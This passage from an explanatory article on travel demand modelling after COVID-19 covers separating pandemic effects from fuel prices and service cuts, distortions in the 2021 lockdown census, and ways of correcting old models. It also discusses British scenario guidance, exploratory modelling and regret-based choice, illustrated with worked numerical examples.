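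Take fuel. Its price rose by 18.8% more than general inflation. The long-run elasticity of car traffic is about −0.3, which would mean a fall of 5.6%, but drivers need years to respond fully, by moving house or buying a smaller car. Hanson and Simmonds therefore cut the response by 30–50% and arrived at a fall of 2–4%. They treated the other causes similarly:

| Change from 2019 to 2022 | Car traffic | Bus trips | Rail trips |
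|---|---|---|---|
| Population growth | +1% | +1% | +1% |
| Fuel prices | −2 to −4% | | |
| Fares | | −2 to −3% | about 0 |
| Fewer services | | −3 to −5% | −4 to −6% |
| Expected change | about −2% | −5 to −7% | −3 to −5% |
| Actual change | −6% | −22% | −18% |
| Remainder | about −4% | about −16% | about −14% |

They call the remainder a likely direct consequence of the pandemic. This assumes that nothing important is missing from the list. The list counts rail strikes only through cancelled services. It omits the squeeze on household budgets, which they expected to have a small effect but could not quantify, and the earlier downward trend in commuting and shopping, which would have lowered travel even without the pandemic. The remainder also includes any error in the elasticities, which describe how passengers responded in ordinary years.

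The method also treats service cuts as separate from the pandemic, although Hanson and Simmonds acknowledge that lost fare revenue caused some of them. If the pandemic caused all of the rail cuts, its total effect on rail was 18–20%, not 14%. The smaller figure is right for predicting ridership when the timetable is known, and the larger one for estimating the pandemic's total effect on the railway.

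The bus column has a smaller error, because its 12% cut in bus mileage excludes London while its 22% fall in trips includes it. The cut across Great Britain was about 10%, and using that figure would make the remainder slightly larger.

The survey shows a larger fall in car travel than the traffic counts do. Traffic fell by 6%, but reported miles driven per person fell by 15%, and population growth accounts for only about one percentage point of the gap. Hanson and Simmonds settle on a lasting reduction of 5–10% in trips per person. The 2024 diaries fit the lower half of that range.

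The change that remains in a single year cannot show what will last, as rail travel shows. The Department for Transport's survey recorded 21 rail trips per person in both 2019 and 2024. Few people in the survey travel by train, so the figure fluctuates, and the fall to 18 trips in 2025 may partly reflect the new diary. Official rail statistics, however, show passenger journeys growing by another 6% in 2025. Much of the 14% reduction in rail travel that appeared to be due to the pandemic in 2022 was probably temporary.

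### Crowded trains

Bus and rail lost more than cars did, so Hanson and Simmonds conclude that attitudes to public transport changed as well as the total amount of travel. They estimate the extra loss at 5–15%, after rounding the public transport remainder up to 20%. Their own remainders of 14% and 16% would give about 4–11%.

The survey offers some support for the idea that people turned against public transport, because commuting by rail fell by 33% while commuting by car drivers fell by 12%. But the gap could also come from office workers staying at home, as in the invented city earlier. Leisure trips are a better test because home working affects them less, and those by rail rose by 6% while those by car drivers fell by 3%. Hanson and Simmonds say that public transport lost more than driving for every purpose, but their table contradicts this for leisure trips by rail. Leisure trips by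 bus did fall by 40%, so any aversion to public transport in 2022 was to buses.

There is more direct evidence that passengers came to dislike crowds. In September 2021 only 12% of people in an official survey had no health concerns about travelling by rail. The passenger watchdog Transport Focus found that 25–30% of people gave personal safety or wanting to avoid public transport as a reason for not using it in early 2021, and about 15% did so by that December. Hanson and Simmonds also cite 2021 experiments by Shelat and colleagues and by Aghabayk and colleagues. These asked people to choose between hypothetical trips and found that their perception of crowding had changed. A 2023 study by Yap and colleagues found that people disliked crowded vehicles more than before the pandemic.

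Models represent this aversion by counting a minute in a full vehicle as more than a minute. For example, 20 minutes in a packed train might have counted as 30 before the pandemic and as 36 afterwards. With the town's cost sensitivity of 0.1, those six extra minutes would cut the odds of choosing the train by 45%. But 20 minutes in a train with plenty of free seats would still count as 20. The aversion therefore fades as passengers leave and crowding eases. It can keep ridership down on the busiest trains, but it can't explain why a quiet bus lost half its shoppers. If a modeller lowers the mode constant instead, every service becomes less attractive in the model, and the model will underestimate ridership on a new line with spare seats.

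Hanson and Simmonds warn that researchers measured these effects while behaviour was still changing, so the aversion may have faded since. Averages can also shift even if no individual's preferences change. Dutch researchers, for example, found signs that business travellers' time had become less valuable, and attributed this to a change in who was travelling.

### A census taken in lockdown

In England and Wales, data on how many people commute from one suburb to another come from the census, held every ten years, because surveys of a few thousand households are too small to measure this. The Department for Transport's national forecasts of population, jobs and trips still start from the 2011 census, so modellers badly needed a new one. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) held it on 21 March 2021, when people had to work at home if they could and non-essential shops were shut.

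Some people were not living in their usual homes. Young adults had left London when bars and hotels closed, some older people had moved in with their children, and perhaps a third of students were away from their term-time address. Nobody knows how many people had moved temporarily. The census also asked where people had lived a year earlier, and ONS advises great caution in treating those moves as typical.

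Workplaces are missing on a larger scale. The census recorded 31.2% of workers as working at home, up from 10.3% in 2011 (the definitions differ slightly), and the form did not ask them for a workplace address. An office worker who was at home at the time of the census but returned to an office in the centre by autumn therefore appears in no commuting flow.

This can distort a model's parameters as well as its totals. In the small town described earlier, 1,800 people commute from Northside to the centre and 900 make the longer trip there from Southside. If half of the first group and two-thirds of the second work at home on census day, while everyone at the business park still travels, the census records 900 commuters to the centre from Northside and 300 from Southside. A modeller who fits the distribution formula to these flows gets a $\beta$ of 0.11 instead of 0.07, which makes distance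 seem a much stronger deterrent than it is. Once everyone is back at work, that model predicts about 800 commuters from Southside to the centre, 11% too few. The example is invented, but the direction of the error is plausible, because in German survey data cited by Moeinaddini, people with long commutes are more likely to work at home.

The census answers about how people travel to work mix current and pre-pandemic journeys. Up to 5.6 million people were on furlough, a scheme under which the government paid much of their wages while they did not work. On-screen instructions told anyone whose journey the pandemic had affected to describe their current circumstances, but separate guidance told people on furlough to describe how they used to travel. Two furloughed waiters could have followed instructions and given different answers, one entering his old bus trip and the other "working from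 home". The data don't show who was on furlough, so ONS can't separate or correct these answers.

People on furlough had to give a workplace address, and those who had moved back in with their parents may have given one that was hundreds of miles away. ONS suggested that the errors from furlough and home working might cancel out in average commuting distances for some industries. Hanson and Simmonds call it "rather over-optimistic" to rely on that, and advise against basing transport models directly on this census.

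ONS's own modellers came to a similar view and decided not to use the 2021 commuting answers. According to ONS's *Technical report*, 54.3% of workers travelled to a fixed workplace in the 2021 census, against 81.0% in 2011. The modellers instead took the same kind of distribution formula as the town's, calibrated it on the 2011 flows and scaled it to the number of workers in 2021. This avoids relying on answers given during the lockdown, but it assumes that distance affects commuters as it did in 2011, and the modellers had no representative survey to check the result against.

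Scotland postponed its census to 2022. Oliver Duke-Williams, writing for the UK Data Service, proposes using the delay as a natural experiment. If commuting in the two countries had changed in parallel since 2011, the difference between their censuses would show how much of the 2021 pattern was due to lockdown. But part of that difference would come from people who changed jobs, moved house or settled into home working during the extra year.

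## How agencies corrected old models and turned to scenarios

English modellers therefore have no reliable new table of who commutes where. Most still have a working model from before the pandemic, and they have to advise on roads and railways before anyone can replace it, so the government has had to tell them what to do with it in the meantime.

### Rebasing and three substitutes

The Department for Transport prefers rebasing, which means rebuilding the model on a newer base year with new data. A model with a base year of 2023 or later needs no further correction, because its counts and surveys already reflect the pandemic's effects on travel. But rebasing is expensive and takes time, and the department expects most models used in the near future to date from before 2020. For these, it suggests correcting either a forecast for the present day or the forecast for the year a scheme opens,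 or scaling the model's final results.

The model of the town in the first section starts from 2010 and predicts 1,190 cars on the road from Northside to the centre in the busiest hour of 2025. Suppose a counter on that road records only 1,000, which is 16% fewer.

The modeller can lower the trip rate in the 2025 forecast until the model gives 1,000 cars, then use the corrected forecast as a new base year. This is the best of the substitutes, because anyone can compare the result with current counts on other roads. But the corrected forecast keeps the old pattern of trips. If all the missing drivers are office workers who used to go to the centre, lowering every household's trip rate makes the forecast for traffic to the business park about 16% too low. A traffic counter near the business park, if the town has one, would reveal the error. The department wants some evidence that the corrected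 model fits, but accepts that it may not meet the usual validation standards.

Correcting the opening-year forecast saves the work of modelling the present day. If a new road opens in 2030, the modeller takes 16% off the forecast for 2030 and bases all later forecasts on the result. The modeller cannot check this correction because there are no traffic counts for 2030 yet. If half of the lost traffic has returned by then, the true loss is 8%, so the 2030 forecast is about 9% too low and the error carries into every later year.

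Scaling the final results is the simplest and riskiest method, because analysts don't rerun the model with less traffic. Suppose a junction improvement saves each driver one minute for every 400 cars on the road. With 1,190 cars, it saves about 3 minutes each, or 3,540 minutes in total. With 1,000 cars, it saves 2.5 minutes each, or 2,500 in total. An analyst who cuts the original benefit by 16% to match the fall in traffic gets 2,975 minutes, which is 19% too high, because the saving per driver has also fallen. The department warns that careless scaling can cause such distortions in an appraisal, and reserves the method for quick decisions and for short-term projections that analysts update regularly.

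Rebasing a model too soon can also introduce errors. Hanson and Simmonds warned in June 2024 that public transport use might not have settled, so a model rebased to 2023 could understate the value of new public transport. Rail journeys later grew, which suggests that they were right about rail. The department does recommend testing a further recovery as a scenario, even with a new base year.

A new base year doesn't correct the formulas either. Hanson and Simmonds ask whether people with long, expensive commutes now stay at home more often than people with short ones. If they do, modellers should stop the standard British practice of forcing the number of commuting trips to match the number of jobs in each district. They also suggest a fairly cheap way to check whether travellers' sensitivity to time and cost has changed, by estimating it separately for each of several years of the National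 Travel Survey. An agency could do this before paying for a full rebuild.

### Five per cent off the national forecast

The department itself scaled final results for its 2022 national road traffic projections. The model's base year was 2015, and analysts calculated the correction in March 2022. They estimated what demand would have been without the pandemic by adding 3% to the February 2020 level for two years of ordinary growth. They compared observed travel with this estimate, by mode and purpose, and put the loss at 6% for commuting, 9% for business and 4% for other trips. After consulting others, they reduced projected car traffic by 5%.

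If traffic in February 2020 was 100, the counterfactual is 103, and taking off 5% leaves about 98. Only about 2 points of the correction represent a fall below the February level. The other 3 represent growth that the analysts assumed would have happened without the pandemic. If traffic would have stayed flat instead, the correction would be about 2%.

Annual statistics suggest that the correction was too small. Car traffic in 2022 was 6% below 2019, or about 10% below the level expected with the same assumed growth of 1.5% a year. Higher fuel prices account for 2–4 points of that gap, and a model with the right fuel price would already include them. The remaining gap is 6–8 points. The winter reference level, which makes traffic later in the year look higher, may explain part of the difference between this gap and the correction.

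The single percentage also does not show which trips drivers gave up. In the 2022 travel diaries, car drivers had given up a far larger share of their commuting and business trips than of their leisure trips, so a uniform cut of 5% leaves too many cars in the weekday rush hour and too few at the weekend. This matters little for a national total but a good deal for modelling a junction that jams at 8 a.m. The department points out that its analysts could have applied the separate reductions for each trip purpose.

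The department still recommends its national growth factors for the years after the base year. It concedes that the trip rates behind them may have changed but expects the growth rates to hold, because they agree with official projections of population and the economy. This is plausible if the pandemic caused a single drop in trip rates, but less so if home working keeps spreading.

### Two agencies out of nineteen

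Caltrans (2025) surveyed all 44 of California's regional planning agencies for a review of regional travel models, and 25 replied. Just over half (53%) said they had calibrated and validated their model in the previous two years. But most of them had used a pre-pandemic base year, so they had fitted their models to travel patterns that had since changed. Only about 10% had recalibrated to later data.

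A larger group, 37%, had made some adjustment for the pandemic. Some had added home working based on local surveys, and others had partly changed the pattern of trips to reflect closed businesses. The percentages are consistent with 19 answers, which would make 10% two agencies and 37% seven. Of the 44 agencies, 19 did not reply at all, so the statewide figures could be quite different.

Caltrans also examined six of the models in detail, including those for the Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay and San Diego areas. None had a base year within the previous five years, the usual standard. When asked about their next update, 58% of agencies worried about funding and 53% about collecting new data. Caltrans thinks agencies caused some of these problems themselves, because several large ones chose activity-based models when simpler ones would satisfy the law, and now struggle to maintain them. A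 four-step model that an agency can afford to update may well forecast better than a more complex one that still has a 2016 base year.

Most of the agencies also prepare a single future pattern of homes and jobs, so even a recalibrated model gives them only one forecast. Moeinaddini notes that little data exists from after 2022, which makes it hard to tell recovery from lasting change. Updating the base year can't resolve this, so planners who must act before the answer is known need another way to look ahead.

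### Looking for a precedent

The obvious way is to ask what happened last time. In their 2021 study of Chicago, Liu and colleagues reviewed how terrorist attacks and epidemics of the previous 30 years had affected travel:

| Event | Effect on travel |
|---|---|
| Sarin attack, Tokyo, 1995 | No detectable change in subway use |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | US air travel down over 30% that month, and still 11.6% below the expected level in December 2002 |
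| SARS, Hong Kong, 2003 | Metro ridership down 25% at the peak, but only 1% over the year |
| Train bombings, Madrid, 2004 | Train ridership down 4–6% for two months |
| Bombings, London, 2005 | Underground ridership down about 8% over four months |

Liu and colleagues found that, of the events they reviewed, only the attacks of 11 September affected travel for more than a year. Partly for this reason, they thought Chicago's rail ridership might recover as travel had after those events, though they warned that no recent epidemic had lasted as long as the COVID-19 pandemic.

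Ridership did not recover that way. The Chicago radio station WBEZ (2024) reported that the city's transit ridership in 2023 was 54% of its 2019 level. Washington's metro system had lost more passengers in 2020 but was back to 61% by 2023.

The comparison went wrong because the team had chosen events that might have frightened people away from a mode of transport, so the review measures how long fear lasts. It was a good guide to that, since fear in Chicago did fade rather quickly, as Ouyang later told Reel. But many of Chicago's office workers did not go back to their offices after COVID-19, unlike Hong Kong's after SARS.

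The review did contain a better precedent, a study of American air travel that attributed the long slump after 2001 to airport screening, which added time to every trip and continued after the fear of flying had passed. Liu and colleagues noted that more home working might likewise reduce ridership for a long time. A planner in 2021 could have used the precedents to ask which causes of the fall in ridership would outlast the virus, but not to estimate how much of the fall would last.

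### Futures without probabilities

In *The Use of Scenarios in Transport Modelling and Appraisal*, a paper for the Department for Transport, Rohr and Batley sort planning problems by how much analysts know about the future. When analysts have credible probabilities, they can use Monte Carlo analysis, which runs a model many times with random inputs to calculate an average result and a range. Under "deep uncertainty", analysts don't know or can't agree on the probabilities, the model, or how to value the outcomes. Rohr and Batley think the spread of hybrid working falls into this category. Monte Carlo analysis would still produce a precise-looking distribution, but it would be based on made-up probabilities.

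The alternative is to forecast several scenarios and look for a plan that performs acceptably in all of them, which planners call a robust plan. Rohr and Batley found broad agreement that infrastructure should be robust, but no agreement on how to measure robustness or how many scenarios to run.

In *COVID-19 impacts on mobility and travel demand*, Shemer, Shayanfar and colleagues (2022) ran Maryland's transport model under several scenarios. They varied home working, household income, discretionary travel, distance learning, online shopping, the number of people per car, and mode choice. They took the values for home working from employer surveys and those for online shopping from shopping data. The planned investments improved network-wide performance in every scenario, so the researchers concluded that the investments were justified.

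That conclusion goes too far. The town's junction improvement saves 3,540 minutes in the busiest hour with 1,190 cars, but about 1,730 minutes with 30% fewer cars. It improves the network in both cases, but half the benefit may not cover the cost. To justify an investment, an analyst has to compare benefits with costs in each scenario. The Maryland runs better support a more limited conclusion, that an old model can produce a range of futures if someone supplies the changes in behaviour as inputs.

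Britain requires some scenario analysis for every transport scheme, though for small schemes it can be purely qualitative. The analysis starts from a core scenario, which combines official projections of population, income and fuel prices with policies that the government has both adopted and funded. The department says this is not an expected value. It leaves out policies that seem likely but have no funding, as well as major shocks. Schemes without their own national scenarios must use the department's seven common analytical scenarios. These include high and low economic growth, rapid technological change, and a "behavioural change" scenario in which trip rates keep falling for another 20 years.

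A simpler method for small schemes creates high and low scenarios by adding a margin to the core scenario and subtracting it. For roads, the margin is 4% of base-year traffic after one year and grows with the square root of time, reaching 16% after 16 years and a maximum of 24% after 36. The calculation for buses uses 3% instead of 4%.

These margins would have been far too narrow if applied to a 2019 base. The road margin is 4% after one year, but British car traffic fell by about 25% in 2020. By 2022 the margin would have been 7%. Traffic was 6% below 2019 that year, which would have been within the range only if the core scenario had predicted less than 1% growth over three years. Bus journeys were down 22% in 2022, against a margin of 5%. Planners should not treat the low-growth scenario as a bad case, because the road margins are based on ordinary uncertainty about the economy and fuel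 prices, and the department describes the public transport margins as a rule of thumb.

The Department for Transport's guidance of December 2025 mistakenly suggested that scenarios should cover a range of 50% more or less travel demand than the core scenario. *Forthcoming changes* (2026) corrected this in April 2026 by applying the 50% to growth. If traffic in the core scenario grows by 20% between the base year and the forecast year, one scenario should have growth of 10% or less and another 30% or more. Under the mistaken wording, the range would have been from 40% below base-year traffic to 80% above it.

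The new rule sets a minimum spread between scenarios, but that minimum depends on how much growth the core scenario predicts, which has little to do with how uncertain the forecast is. If the core scenario predicts 2% growth, scenarios with 1% and 3% growth satisfy the rule. A commuter railway could easily have a core forecast like that even if it has lost a quarter of its passengers and doesn't know whether they will return.

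The department also suggests a more useful exercise for planners who write their own scenarios for a scheme. They ask what would have to be true for the scheme to be excellent value for money, and what would make it very poor value. They write five to eight stories that answer one of these questions, then model the most extreme ones. Because the exercise starts from the decision, it should identify the conditions that matter for this scheme, even if they matter for no other.

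The government accounts for the small chance of a national catastrophe separately, by including 1% a year in its discount rate, according to the Department for Transport's *TAG Uncertainty Toolkit* (2026). This reduces the weight of a benefit 30 years away by about a quarter. The reduction is the same for every scheme, so it can't help a planner choose the one that would cope best with another pandemic.

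### Running the model over many parameter sets

Seven scenarios can miss the combination of conditions that would make a project fail, so exploratory modelling tests hundreds or thousands of combinations. The analyst lists the uncertain quantities, gives each a range, runs the model for each combination of values, and then looks for what the cases where the project fails have in common.

A small version works by hand. Take the larger city from earlier, where transit has 40% of trips. Two things are uncertain: how many trips of all kinds people have stopped making, and how far transit's attractiveness, $V$, has fallen. Suppose a planned tram line is worth building only if transit ridership is at least 55% of its old level. The table gives ridership as a percentage of that level:

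| Trips lost | No drop in $V$ | Drop of 0.25 | Drop of 0.5 | Drop of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 85 | 72 | **49** |
| 10% | 90 | 77 | 65 | **44** |
| 20% | 80 | 68 | 58 | **39** |
| 30% | 70 | 60 | **50** | **34** |

The line fails in the five combinations in bold. A drop of 1 in $V$ makes it fail even if no trips disappear, while losing 30% of all trips does not by itself. It is therefore more important for the planner to find out how people feel about transit than how many of them work at home.

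The share of failures depends on which columns the analyst chose, so five failures out of 16 do not mean a 31% chance of failure. Adding a column for a drop of 1.5 would produce four more failures and raise the share to 45%, even though nothing about the city would have changed.

Exploratory modelling also shows how much a forecast depends on parameters that calibration can't determine. In the earlier bus example, three different reactions to infection risk fitted the survey equally well but gave very different forecasts for a pandemic. Modellers normally keep only one set of parameters. A planner who had kept all three in 2019 would have seen that the forecast depended almost entirely on a number nobody had measured. But exploratory modelling only varies what is already in the model, so somebody would first have had to think of including infection risk.

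The method also takes a great deal of computing. A thousand runs of the New York simulation would take one computer ten months. Rohr and Batley describe the method as still emerging in transport and hard to combine with existing travel models. They would like researchers to study whether simple models are better suited to uncertainty than complex ones. Simple models probably are better for this purpose, because a thousand runs of a rough model can reveal a weakness that seven runs of a detailed one would not.

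### Choosing by regret

Once the scenarios exist, somebody still has to choose. Suppose a transit agency expects ridership to settle at 50%, 75% or 100% of its old level and has no idea which. It can run full service, run reduced service and sell the spare vehicles, or run reduced service and keep those vehicles in reserve. The net benefits, in invented millions a year, are:

| | Recovery to 50% | Recovery to 75% | Recovery to 100% |
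|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | −20 | 10 | 40 |
| Reduced service | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| Reduced service, vehicles in reserve | 0 | 10 | 34 |

A plan's regret in a scenario is how much less it yields than the best plan for that scenario. If ridership settles at 50%, the best plan is reduced service, which yields 5. Full service yields −20, so its regret is 25.

| Regret | Recovery to 50% | Recovery to 75% | Recovery to 100% | Largest regret |
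|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | 25 | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| Reduced service | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Reduced service, vehicles in reserve | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Keeping vehicles in reserve has the smallest maximum regret, 6 million a year, although it is not the best plan in any scenario. Compared with selling the vehicles, keeping them costs the agency 5 million a year if ridership stays at half and 2 million if it reaches three-quarters, but the agency gains 14 million if all riders return.

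Robustness has no agreed definition, so agencies can use other reasonable rules and reach different answers. An agency that wants the best worst case should choose reduced service, which never yields less than 5. One that can't survive a loss can accept either of the reduced plans.

The answer also depends on which scenarios the agency includes in the table, even though calculating regret requires no probabilities. If the agency had left out a recovery to 50% as too gloomy, the largest regrets would be 2 for full service, 20 for reduced service and 6 for the reserve. The agency would then choose full service, and would lose 20 million a year if recovery reached only 50%.

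### Does a range of forecasts help anyone decide?

Hanson and Simmonds object to how Britain uses its common scenarios. Only the behavioural change scenario continues the long decline in trip rates. The core scenario assumes that the decline has stopped, and business cases tend to present it as the central view, regardless of the guidance on expected values. Forecasts of demand and benefits are then likely to be too high. Hanson and Simmonds call "merely expressing uncertainty" unsatisfactory because it leaves decision makers to judge how far trip rates will fall without any basis for doing so.

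The size of the effect supports them. If trip rates fell by 1% a year for 20 years, traffic would be about 18% lower, other things being equal, and the benefit of the town's junction improvement would fall by a third. A minister shown one business case with the full benefit and another with two-thirds of it, with no indication of which to believe, learns little more than that the future is uncertain.

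Their remedy is to make communications technology an input to travel forecasts, like population or income. The first step is to measure its use properly, for example by the chance that a worker is at home on a given day and the share of goods that people buy online. Researchers would then estimate how these measures affect each kind of trip, and forecasters would use projections of them to predict travel. Scotland has already done something similar for a national review of transport projects. Modellers projected home working and video calls by occupation and industry, and used these projections to forecast commuting and business travel.

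This would be an improvement, but it replaces uncertainty about trip rates with uncertainty about technology. Hanson and Simmonds acknowledge this. They expect artificial intelligence to change which jobs people can do from home, and would still use scenarios to allow for that. The department maintains that nobody can reliably identify a most likely level of future travel. If so, an analyst who gives a single best estimate is presenting a guess as knowledge.

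Analysts can help the board judge how likely each recovery is without making that judgement themselves. In the agency's table, full service does 6 million better than the reserve in a full recovery and 20 million worse in a recovery to 50%, so it is better on average only if a full recovery is more than 3.3 times as likely. Selling the vehicles beats keeping them if the chance of a full recovery is less than about one in eight, a threshold that is somewhat higher if a recovery to 50% is likely. The board can use these thresholds without exact probabilities, but it has to decide whether a full recovery is very unlikely, and it can ask employers and passengers about that.

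Rohr and Batley found no paper showing how scenario analysis had affected a decision, and they recommend a formal evaluation of the common scenarios. Until someone does that, Hanson and Simmonds's complaint about decision makers and the hope that thresholds would help them are both reasonable but unproven.

### Revising scenarios as data arrive

Online training updates a short-term forecasting model with each new count, but for a scenario, someone has to decide in advance which data would be evidence against it. Rohr and Batley describe adaptive plans, in which planners choose indicators to watch and agree what to do when one reaches a certain value.

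The agency with vehicles in reserve would watch ridership. Suppose reduced service fills up when ridership reaches 70% of its old level, and hiring and training drivers takes a year. Chicago's ridership rose from 35% in 2020 to 54% in 2023, or about 6 points a year. At that pace the agency should start hiring at 64%. If it waits for 70%, passengers will spend a year on overcrowded buses, and some may buy cars. To avoid reacting to a single unusual month, the agency might wait for three in a row at or above 64%, each compared with the same month of 2019.

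Ridership alone can't show which scenario is coming true, because home working and a dislike of transit can both lower it. Each scenario should therefore include a prediction about something besides total ridership, such as the gap between weekend and weekday ridership, which pointed to home working on New York's subway. Agencies need to know the cause because home working calls for a different timetable, while a dislike of transit calls for cleaner or less crowded trains.

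Inputs need checking as well. British planners keep an uncertainty log, a table of every assumption with its likely range, and the Department for Transport expects them to repeat scenarios when an important entry changes. The department's *Forthcoming change*, a notice about new appraisal data, compares the latest population projection with the common scenarios and finds it at the centre of their range. This is only weak evidence that the range is wide enough, particularly as it covers population in 2100, although a projection outside the range would have shown that it was too narrow. The department is revising the scenarios anyway. It announced the work in December 2025 in *TAG uncertainty scenarios* (2025) and was still updating the plans in May 2026.

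Comparing old scenarios with what happened is a harder test. *Impact of Service Cuts, Telecommuting and COVID Risk Perception on Ridership* summarises simulations that Argonne, an American research laboratory, ran with Chicago's transit authority during the pandemic. In the simulations, more home working and lingering worry about infection lowered ridership by about 20–40% even with no service cuts, and added 1.5 to 8.5 minutes to each car trip. Actual ridership in 2023 was 46% below 2019, a bigger fall than in any of these cases. But they assumed full service, and the transit authority lists service levels and reliability among the factors that affect an agency's recovery. The modellers should therefore rerun the old scenarios with the service that passengers got in 2023 before widening the range. If ridership still comes out too high, the assumptions about home working or fear were too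 mild.
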